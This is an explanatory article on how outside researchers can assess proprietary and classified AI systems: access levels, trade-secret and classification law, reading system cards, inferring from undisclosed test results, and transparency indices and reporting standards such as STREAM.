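# Studying proprietary and classified AI systems from public information

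## What can outsiders see of a proprietary or classified AI system?

A proprietary AI system belongs to a company that keeps at least part of how the system works secret. A classified AI system is one about which a government restricts information by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Outside researchers who want to know whether such a system is safe have three sources of information: what the owner publishes, the system's answers if they can query it, and traces elsewhere, such as a notice that an agency wants to buy it.

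Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that academics historically did most of their evaluation on models whose parameters, data and methods were open to everyone, but that developers of some leading systems have since kept most details private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments now rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, and that such information rarely shows the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

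### Four things an owner can hide

"The system is secret" can mean several things, and it helps to separate them:

- the model itself, meaning its weights (the numbers that training has set) and the design of the network that uses them;
- how the developer made it, including the training data, the code and the choices made along the way;
- how the developer or anyone else tested it, with the questions, the settings, the results and the failures;
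- how people use it: who operates it, on what data, with what tools and under what supervision.

An owner can reveal some aspects of an AI system and hide others. Anyone can question a popular chatbot, even if its weights and training data are private. The weights of an open-weight model are public, but an army that installs it may classify everything about its use of the model.

Use is probably the easiest of the four to forget. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the same model can perform quite differently depending on its scaffolding, the software that builds its prompts and lets it act in repeated steps. Someone who knows the model thoroughly may therefore still know little about the system that soldiers or customers use.

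### Three kinds of access

Black-box access means only sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs. White-box access means examining or altering a model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while working on an input). There are many levels of access between these two, where the developer shows some internal values and withholds others. Outside-the-box access means getting information about how people built, tested and used the system from sources such as data, code, logs, internal results and staff.

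Suppose an auditor suspects that a language model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can tell the model she is conservative, ask a question, then start again as a liberal, ask the same question and compare the answers. This may reveal pandering, but if it doesn't, she has learned only that the model did not pander on the questions she asked.

With white-box access, she can run a different test, which Casper and colleagues describe. She tries to train a classifier, a small program that sorts cases into classes, to predict the user's declared politics from the model's activations. If it fails, the model does not seem to carry the information forward in a form it could act on. That is better evidence of absence than any number of clean answers, though Casper and colleagues admit that they are describing imperfect methods.

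Suppose the model does pander and she wants to know why. With outside-the-box access, she can read the records of the people who rated the model's answers during training, and may find that they rewarded agreement. Casper and colleagues give a related example of an auditor who knows that a developer collected its human training data from an unrepresentative group, and so knows which social biases to look for.

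Once a commercial product is on sale, the public usually has black-box access to it, plus limited outside-the-box access through whatever the developer has published. For a classified system, the public often has neither. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argues that it is not, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum.

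### Three kinds of secrecy

The law treats secrets differently depending on whose they are. This section describes American law, since most of the companies and much of the military evidence are American.

A company can decide what to guard as a trade secret without official approval. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information qualifies if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. The owner also chooses who may see it, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. Under the Code's chapter on trade secrets, a copy of which is published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a person who steals a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that this will injure the owner, faces up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the person intends or knows that the theft will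 benefit a foreign government. The owner can also sue. An exception that matters for safety protects people from liability under trade secret law when they tell a government official or a lawyer, in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover telling a journalist or publishing a paper.

Only the government can classify information, under rules set by the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate this power may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The level depends on the expected damage: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

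To see classified material, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The last condition excludes most researchers, even those with a clearance, because it requires a finding that the person needs the information to carry out or assist a government function. An interest in safety does not meet that condition. Waiting for declassification helps little, because an official who can't name an earlier release date normally sets one ten years away, and may set it up to twenty-five years away, by which time an AI model is obsolete.

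Employees and contractors who reveal classified information can lose their access or their jobs. They may also be prosecuted, though the Congressional Research Service (2017) explains that no single statute makes every unauthorized disclosure a crime. Prosecutors rely on the Espionage Act and related laws, and punishments range from long imprisonment for spying to much lighter penalties for offenses such as failing to report a loss.

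Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is the least known of the three categories and covers many documents. It is unclassified information that the US government holds, or that someone holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), an agency can designate information as CUI only if it fits a category on a public register kept by the National Archives. People can be given access if it furthers a lawful government purpose. This test is looser than need to know, and contractors and state officials can meet it. Agencies can also release some CUI to members of the public who request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sanctions for misuse of CUI* (2016), the penalties are administrative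 action against agency staff and whatever the underlying law provides. A contractor's duties come mainly from its agreement with the agency.

Trade secrecy, controlled unclassified information (CUI) rules and classification can all apply to one system. A company may hold a model's weights as a trade secret, an agency may mark its report on the company's performance as CUI, and a military command may classify the missions on which it uses the model. A researcher who gets past one of these barriers still faces the others.

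The law on combining public facts also differs between proprietary and classified systems. Information that others can readily find out is not a trade secret, but the Obama administration's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone.

### Why owners keep secrets

The most obvious reason for secrecy is commercial. Developers spend heavily to learn which data to collect and how to filter it, and a rival who knew their methods could avoid that expense. Even small disclosures can reveal something about a model. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities, the model's scores for how likely each possible next word is.

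Misuse is another concern. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filters. Records of safety tests can also be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues mention that full transcripts might contain hazardous details about particular pathogens or reveal ways around a safeguard.

Companies and governments both worry about adversaries. An attacker who knows the score at which a filter blocks a request can adjust requests to fall just below it. The stakes are higher in war, where an enemy who learned which weather or camouflage causes a target-recognition program to fail would try to arrange those conditions. The Obama administration's order accordingly lists the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems among the subjects that officials may classify.

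These are good reasons, and critics of secrecy mostly accept them. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper outside scrutiny, call many safety-relevant details "legitimately confidential" and argue for auditors who see private material and publish their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably control the risk of leaks with measures used in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire. Such access would directly help only a small number of reviewers.

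But commercial and security reasons do not cover everything that owners withhold. A data recipe is worth money and a list of working attacks is dangerous, but it is hard to see what a rival or a terrorist would gain from learning how many times a developer ran a test. Owners also want to avoid looking bad, though nobody offers that as a justification. The Obama administration's order forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or conceal violations of law, while the definition of a trade secret includes no such restriction.

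### What researchers read

Seven types of document make up most of the public evidence. None is written mainly for outside researchers, so it helps to know why each exists.

| Document | Who writes it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, when it releases a model | To describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards to customers, regulators and the public |
| Safety framework | The developer | To state in advance which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them |
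| Risk report | The developer | To argue how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place, often for several models together |
| White paper | A company, an agency or a research group | To explain a technology or win support for an approach |
| Strategy | A government or one of its departments | To set priorities, justify spending and signal intentions to allies and rivals |
| Test report | A government test office or an outside evaluator | To tell the people who decide on purchase, release or use whether the system works |
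| Procurement notice | A government contracting office | To invite bids or record an award |

How far a researcher can rely on a document depends partly on why it was written. A developer that writes a system card has a product to sell, and Brundage and colleagues compare the arrangement to companies "checking their own homework". A contracting officer has no stake in a model's reputation and may inadvertently reveal a use that no press release mentions, but she describes what her agency wants, which may differ from what it gets. Strategies are even weaker evidence of the facts, because they describe intentions.

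### Checking a single claim

Developers publish claims such as "the model did not reach our danger threshold." In an invented example, a developer asks a model 50 questions about a dangerous pathogen and the model answers 20 correctly, so its score is 40 percent, below the developer's threshold of 50 percent. Reporting standards differ on how much background a developer should give, but a reader would need at least the following to check the claim.

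1. The model version. Developers often go on changing a model until release and after it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one that customers get.

2. Whether the safeguards were on. Say the model refused 15 of the 50 questions and the developer counted refusals as wrong answers. Of the 35 questions it attempted, it got 20 right, which is 57 percent and over the line. (The refused questions may have been harder, so 57 is not the true figure either.) A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion. It does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

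3. The test items. With only 50 questions, chance alone gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 26 to 54 percent around a score of 40, so the threshold lies inside the margin of error. The reader would also want to know what the questions ask for, since reciting a textbook and rescuing a failed experiment are different skills, and whether the model had met them in training. A developer may have good reason to keep the questions private. It can still publish their number and kind.

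4. The effort spent drawing out the capability, which researchers call elicitation. Did the model get one attempt or ten, and could it use a search engine or run code? If it has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, then ten tries give it a 65 percent chance of solving the task at least once. That helps a malicious user only if he can recognise the right answer, but sometimes he can. Testers in a hurry tend to find less than the model can do.

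5. A human baseline. Forty percent sounds low until one learns that specialists score 35.

6. The threshold itself: who set it, when, and why at 50 percent rather than 30. A developer that fixed the line before the test has made a stronger claim than one that drew it afterwards. Charnock and colleagues name poorly calibrated thresholds among the faults that outside evaluators could expose if they saw a company's internal results and methods.

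A sceptical reader could learn something by testing the released product with her own questions, but the results would not be conclusive. Charnock and colleagues explain that a commercial model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that query limits may leave her with too few runs for sound statistics. The developer could publish most of the information she lacks in a few lines of a system card without revealing a recipe or an attack.

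An outside researcher usually can't query a classified system at all. She can ask the agency for its test records, but the Obama administration's order on classified information lets the agency refuse to confirm or deny that any exist if their existence is itself classified.

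## What can be inferred when a developer or a government says nothing?

System cards often lack results for tests that a reader cares about. The developer may have skipped the test, or run it and withheld the result, and the card looks the same either way. How much the reader can infer depends on why the result is missing.

### Why the gaps are not random

Selective disclosure is publication in which the chance that a result appears depends on what the result is. Statisticians describe the withheld results as data "missing not at random". If a clerk loses one file in ten regardless of what they contain, the remaining files are still a fair sample. If he throws out the embarrassing ones, the remaining files are misleading, and collecting more in the same way doesn't correct the bias.

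Outsiders can seldom measure the distortion, because they can't see the withheld results. Medicine is an exception because a company seeking US approval for a drug must report all its later-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can compare the full list with what journals published. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, did this for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. For older antidepressants, *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that companies published all but one of the 38 positive trials, while only 11 percent of negative trials were reported in line with the FDA's conclusions. Some of the negative trials were never published, and others were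 written up to look like successes.

The newer drugs' average benefit over placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so a doctor who read only the journals would have overestimated the benefit by about a fifth. Turner and colleagues caution that they had few trials, all of one class of drug, and that they did not study safety.

The public has no comparable list of every test an AI company ran. The nearest evidence comes from social media. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company on a measure that failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the bans were Facebook's first attempt or the first one that worked, though Bak-Coleman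 and colleagues think the second is more likely.

The case for suspecting that a silent AI developer is hiding bad results rests mostly on incentives. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which supports better model cards (short reports similar to system cards), concedes that developers have reason to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. This incentive is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that a particular company hid a particular result.

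### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to turn such a suspicion into a number. Start with a probability for each explanation before looking. Multiply it by the chance of seeing silence if that explanation were true. Then divide by the sum of these products over all the explanations, so that the new probabilities add up to one:

P(explanation given silence) = P(explanation) × P(silence given explanation) ÷ P(silence)

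Before reading a hypothetical company's system card, a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the company ran a certain safety test and it went well, a 20 percent chance that it ran the test and it went badly, and a 30 percent chance that it never ran the test. She also thinks the company publishes good results 80 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent of the time. If it never ran the test, it has no results to publish. The system card doesn't mention the test.

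| Explanation | Before looking | Chance of silence | Product | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the test, went well | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Ran the test, went badly | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Did not run the test | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The products add up to 0.58, and dividing each by 0.58 gives the last column. Before she looked, a good result was two and a half times as probable as a bad one, but now a bad result is nearly twice as probable as a good one. The most likely explanation is still that the company didn't run the test, and a reader who concluded that it was hiding a bad result would be wrong about two times in three.

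The same habits make the company's published results look better than its tests as a whole. It publishes a good result with probability 0.40 (0.5 × 0.8) and a bad one with probability 0.02, so about 95 percent of the results such companies publish are good, though only 71 percent of their tests go well.

If a classified military programme publishes 2 percent of its results, whether good or bad, its silence is very weak evidence. The chance of silence is 0.98 after a good result, 0.98 after a bad one and 1 if nobody ran the test. A reader who started with probabilities of 0.50 for a good result, 0.20 for a bad one and 0.30 for no test would end with the same probabilities, to two decimals. Selective publication might not change this much. If the programme released one in ten good results and no bad ones, everything it published would be good news, but silence would still only shift the reader's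 probabilities to 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32.

Silence is informative only when readers had reason to expect publication. If a company reported the same test for its last three models and omits it for the fourth, or promised the result in its safety framework and doesn't publish it, the omission needs explaining. Much less can be inferred if the company has never mentioned the test, or if it released the model yesterday and says a fuller report will follow.

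The method's weak point is that somebody has to supply the publication rates. If the company in the example published only 30 percent of its good results, perhaps because it writes short system cards, the three probabilities after silence would be 0.42, 0.22 and 0.36, and a good result would remain the most likely explanation. It would also be a mistake to count ten gaps in one document as ten separate pieces of evidence, because they may all come from a single decision to keep the document short.

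### Giving a range instead of a guess

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades studying what one can conclude from incomplete data without guessing at the missing part, an approach called partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when the data and the assumptions one is willing to defend narrow it to a range but not a single value.

Suppose a government has 100 AI programmes. Public documents give test results for 40 of them, and 30 of the 40 passed. If all 60 undocumented programmes would fail, the pass rate for the full 100 is 30 percent. If all 60 would pass, it is 90 percent. The true rate must lie within this range, but the documents can't be used to narrow it further. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) shows that the width of such a range always equals the share of the data that is missing, here 60 percentage points.

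Unlike the margin of error around a test score, this range does not shrink as the sample grows. A developer who asks a model 5,000 questions instead of 50 gets a much narrower interval. But a researcher who studies 1,000 programmes instead of 100, and again finds documents for 40 percent of them with the same pass rate, still gets a range of 30 to 90 percent. Only better data can narrow it. If an inspector with access picked 20 of the original 60 undocumented programmes at random and found that 8 passed, she could estimate that about 24 of the 60 would pass. Adding the 30 documented programmes that passed gives a total of about 54 percent, with some sampling error.

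Without an inspector, a researcher can narrow the range only by assuming something. She has several options.

The strongest assumption is that the undocumented programmes resemble the documented ones, so that 75 percent of them would pass too. The range then narrows to exactly 75 percent. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and researchers in many fields use it to fill in gaps. Manski considers it rarely credible except in an ideal randomized experiment, where chance decides which outcomes the researcher sees. Agencies don't choose at random which programmes to document. Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that nobody can refute the assumption from the public record, because it concerns results that nobody outside has seen.

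A milder assumption is that undocumented programmes do no better than documented ones. At most 45 of the 60 would then pass, and the range becomes 30 to 75 percent. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) analyses a similar approach, in which a researcher who can't defend the assumption that two quantities are equal assumes only that one is no greater than the other. The assumption about undocumented programmes is plausible if agencies like to publicise success. It could still be wrong, for example if the most capable systems are also the most secret, and again no public document could refute it.

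Assumptions that link groups of programmes can sometimes be tested. Suppose two agencies each run 50 of the 100 programmes. Agency A has documented 30, of which 28 passed, so the share of all its programmes that would pass is between 56 and 96 percent. Agency B has documented 10, of which 2 passed, so its share is between 4 and 84 percent. If both agencies have the same true share, it must be between 56 and 84 percent, where the ranges overlap. If the ranges didn't overlap, the assumption of a common share would be false. Because they do, the assumption could be true, but it is implausible if one agency's systems sort invoices and the other's identify targets.

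Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Critics reply that honest ranges are often too wide to be useful. Jiang and Ding (2018) agree in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, which is why they look for extra information to narrow them. But even a range of 30 to 90 percent rules out an official's claim that 95 percent of the programmes pass and a critic's claim that four in five fail. If the range leaves open whether most programmes pass, the documents don't settle the question, and a researcher who reports 75 percent is relying on her own assumption.

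The researcher may also not know how many secret programmes exist. If there are 50 more that no public document mentions, the range for all 150 runs from 20 to 93 percent. As the number of possible hidden programmes grows, the range approaches 0 to 100 percent. A careful author would therefore limit the claim to programmes whose existence is public.

### When silence gives a firm away

An argument from economics seems to make most of this unnecessary. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one furnace has the lower lifetime cost. A sensible customer wonders what the salesman left off the chart. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom worked out what happens when every customer thinks this way.

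Suppose a hundred developers have models with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay more for a safer model. If nobody publishes, customers assume that any model is average and value it at 50. Every developer with a score above 50 then gains by publishing. Once these have published, customers realise that the silent ones lie below 50 and value them at 25, so the developers between 25 and 50 publish too. The value of the silent models falls to 12.5, and so on, until only the worst developer has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Where it is complete, a reader can treat silence as bad news and nobody needs a law to compel disclosure.

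What can be inferred from silence depends on conditions. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) names two, that quality is verifiable and that disclosure costs nothing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) sets out the two classic reasons why disclosure is only partial, one of which is cost. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, developers that score below 20 keep quiet, and customers correctly value a silent developer's model at 10. (A developer that scores exactly 20 would net 10 either way.) If the cost doubles to 20 points, everyone below 40 keeps quiet.

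The other reason is that customers may not know whether the developer has a result. Suppose that publishing is free, 30 percent of developers never ran the test, no developer can prove that it didn't run the test, and the untested models are average. Developers that score below about 35 can then stay silent and be mistaken for developers that never ran the test. A little under half of the silent developers would be concealing a low score, and customers couldn't tell which ones.

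Bertomeu and colleagues show that even when disclosure is costly, all firms can end up disclosing if terrible outcomes are common enough, because a mediocre firm will then pay a good deal to avoid being mistaken for one of the worst. They also fit their model to managers' forecasts of company earnings and find that managers announce plenty of bad news, which the simple models rule out. They explain this by proposing that disclosure costs vary from firm to firm and that outsiders can't see them. If so, one company may publish a poor result while another withholds a good one, mainly because their disclosure costs differ.

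AI companies meet the conditions only in part. Outsiders can verify only some of their results. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but not a test that used private questions on a version the developer never released. Developers also choose how to measure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta's researchers used a lenient standard of statistical significance in a study of benefits to users' well-being, while Meta's collaborations on possible harms to the 2020 election used stricter ones. One effect on voting that failed the stricter test would have passed the lenient one. A developer with that much freedom may not need to stay silent about a weak result, since it can publish a flattering version.

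Disclosing a bad score may bring lawsuits or regulatory scrutiny, so the results that outsiders most want to see tend to be the riskiest to disclose.

The condition that the audience knows what information exists fails most clearly. Customers know that the model exists but not which tests the developer ran on it, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one with no result. The exception is a test so standard that nobody would believe a large developer had skipped it. A developer can also deliberately avoid collecting data that might show a problem, and then truthfully say it has no such result. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees alleged to Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual-reality products. The employees also alleged that Meta deleted evidence of harm, and the company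 replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

Even when people know that quality varies, they may not discount for it as the theory requires. Erlei and colleagues let participants delegate decisions to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who got no information about quality delegated too little when few of the systems were poor and too much when many were. But the experimenters withheld that information, so the study doesn't show how buyers treat a seller who chooses to say nothing. Evidence from real markets is mixed. Erlei and colleagues report earlier research which found that when food labels were voluntary, makers of healthier products tended to disclose and the others often did not, and that mandatory labels then changed what people bought. The mandatory labels would have added little if buyers had already inferred from a missing label that a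 product was less healthy.

The argument was designed for sellers in a market, and it fails almost completely for secret programmes. A programme manager in a classified unit risks penalties for unauthorised disclosure whether the results are good or bad. If she released a summary, readers could not check it, and they may not know that the programme exists. She also gains little from impressing the public, because the commanders who decide whether to keep the system may already have the full results. Managers therefore stay equally quiet about excellent and dreadful results, as in the 2 percent example. The exception is a programme with an unclassified side that it regularly reports on. If an office publishes a test summary every year for five years and then stops, its silence in the sixth year is worth asking about, though a change in classification rules would explain it as well as a failed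 test would.

### How to word a finding

Most mistakes about silence occur when a researcher writes up "we found no record of a test" as "there was no test". A researcher who has searched public documents can report that a test is not documented, but she needs positive evidence to say it was not done, such as a statement by the owner, an inspector's report or a witness. A 2026 review of military testing practices states this limit of its own findings. An index that scores companies for transparency likewise measures what they document, which may be more or less than what they do.

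Sometimes even "not documented" is too strong. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system that gathers published evaluation results of language models into a common format, claims to cover only what can be derived from the published record. It draws on a community repository and warns that results nobody contributed or collected are missing and probably differ systematically from those it has. A blank on a card may mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it but published nothing, or published a result that the repository missed. Researchers who report that something is "not documented" should therefore state where they looked and up to what date.

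When an author goes further and judges what probably happened, the American intelligence agencies have a useful set of rules. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies. They tie words for likelihood to bands of probability, and analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
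|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

In the example, there is a roughly even chance that the silent company never ran the test (0.52), and it is unlikely that it ran the test and got a bad result (0.31). "Unlikely" is correct by the table but could easily mislead, because many people would read it and stop worrying, even though a 31 percent chance of a concealed safety failure is still a reason to worry. It is better to print the number beside the word.

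ICD 203 also requires analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgment, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst may not state a confidence level, such as "low confidence," in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. The reason is that senior officials were confused when assessments combined the two, according to research by the National Intelligence University. The research also found that analysts based their confidence mainly on the quality of their sources, and some based it on how many assumptions they had made or on the risk of deception. Someone studying AI companies can reasonably base confidence on the same factors.

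Under these rules, a statement about the invented company might read: "The system card, as published on 1 March, contains no result for this test. The developer reported one for each of its last three models. There is a roughly even chance (about 52 percent) that the developer did not run the test this time. Confidence in this estimate is low because it depends on an assumption about how often the developer publishes bad results." The first two sentences are facts that anyone can check. The third is a judgment, and the fourth states the assumption behind it.

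ODNI also asks analysts to identify what would change their minds. In this case, if the developer said it had dropped the test and readers believed it, that would settle the question. An invoice from a contractor who ran the test would rule out the most likely explanation and raise the probability of a concealed bad result from 31 to 64 percent.

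## What do companies' safety documents reveal and omit?

The significance of a gap in a company's documents depends on what companies normally publish. The widest survey of these disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on which companies build other products. The researchers score each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and award a point for each one on which the company has disclosed enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover inputs such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies.

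### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
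| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | new | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | new | Index team |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, and without them the average score would be about 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

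Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15 percent of the available points on average. They also scored low on how much people use their models and for what (25 percent), on computing power (26 percent), and on who the users are, including governments (29 percent).

Companies disclose more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and only three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies favor capability results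 because good ones help sell a model, while published risks may invite lawsuits.

The total is a rough guide for anyone interested in safety, because every indicator counts for one point, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 do, as for publishing a risk evaluation. Other ways of counting give very different results. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models read public documentation and vote on how complete it was. Safety tests and severe risks made up 45 percent of the score. xAI, which tied for last in the index, was among the leaders at about 80 percent. The two projects also used documents for different xAI models, but most of the gap probably comes from what they counted.

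The fall from 58 to 40.7 is a poor measure of change over time. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation". The list of companies changed too. By the scores in the table, the nine companies in both editions lost about 6 points on average, and the seven of those that compiled their own information both times lost about 2. Individual scores moved by large amounts in both directions. Of the seven, IBM and Writer rose and the other five fell.

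Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 on questions that stayed comparable. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell to 30 percent, from 74 percent the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

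### What a search of public sources misses

The first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index are useful to compare because they used the same 100 indicators but gathered the information differently. In 2023, the researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had published, and the average score was 37. In 2024, they asked companies to report on each indicator, and 14 did. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score of 58.

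Even a perfect search at the start of 2024 would therefore have found only about 44 points' worth of information, missing a quarter of what developers were willing to publish when asked. It is unknown how much else they knew but did not disclose.

The shortfall varies widely by company. Among the three companies scored on the same model in both years, AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, Meta from 54 to 60 and OpenAI from 48 to 49. A researcher who relied on a search, while almost exactly right about OpenAI, would have greatly underestimated how much AI21 Labs was prepared to disclose.

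Searches also miss public information. In 2025, Wan and colleagues searched for information on the six companies that had sent no report, and separately had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed for 13 indicators per company, and the people found information that the agent had missed for 8. The agent did best where facts were scattered over many pages, and worst on training data and computing power, where it had to read a few long documents closely. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check everything.

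The six companies whose information the team compiled averaged 25 points, while the seven that compiled their own averaged 54. Part of the difference is that companies that refuse to take part tend to be more secretive anyway. On six indicators that anyone can verify, such as whether the weights are open, the first group averaged 3.5 points and the second 4.6. But that gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so a fair part of a low score like Mistral's may be due to having nobody inside the company to answer questions.

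### A standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests

The index covers a company's disclosures in general. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed way to judge what a system card reports about a single test. It applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM has 28 criteria, though some are alternatives, and each earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The information must be in the system card itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

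Suppose the developer in the earlier pathogen example publishes this entry: "We gave the released model, with its safeguards on, 50 multiple-choice questions about a dangerous pathogen. Three university virologists wrote the questions and answers. The model scored 40 percent. Experts do better. Our threshold is 50 percent, so we are releasing the model with our standard safeguards."

| Part of STREAM | What it asks for | What the developer gave |
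|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability tested and who might misuse it; what score would show that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer | A threshold, with no reason for it |
| Test construction (3) | Number of questions; format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answers | Number, format and authors |
| Grading by people (3), unless multiple choice | Who they were; how they graded; how far they agreed | Does not apply |
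| Grading by a model (3), unless multiple choice | Which model; how it graded; whether anyone checked its grades | Does not apply |
| Elicitation (3) | Version tested; safeguards active and attempts to get round them; methods used to draw out the capability | Version, and that safeguards were on |
| Performance (3) | Average or best score; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions | One score |
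| Baseline with people (3) | Who they were and how the developer recruited them; their scores; their time, tools and incentives | "Experts do better" |
| Baseline without people (2) | Why there is none; some other comparison | Does not apply |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have overturned it; a forecast; time allowed for considering the results; disagreements | A conclusion |

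This entry scores four or five points on the twenty criteria that apply to it. A reader can confirm that 40 percent of 50 is 20 correct answers, and she can put her own questions to the same model, because the developer tested the version it released. She can't check much else. For example, she doesn't know whether refusals counted as wrong answers or whether a second run would have scored 52 percent.

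The threat is one of the criteria because the same score means different things for different attackers. McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, whose success could depend on good laboratory advice. A team of experienced virologists would gain less from the same advice.

Tests tend to give evidence in only one direction. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the capability, but passing shows little. Passing a very hard test is alarming, but failing it doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. STREAM's criterion on scores therefore calls for the developer to state in advance which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability. It gives full credit only if the card also reveals whether the developer chose those scores before the test.

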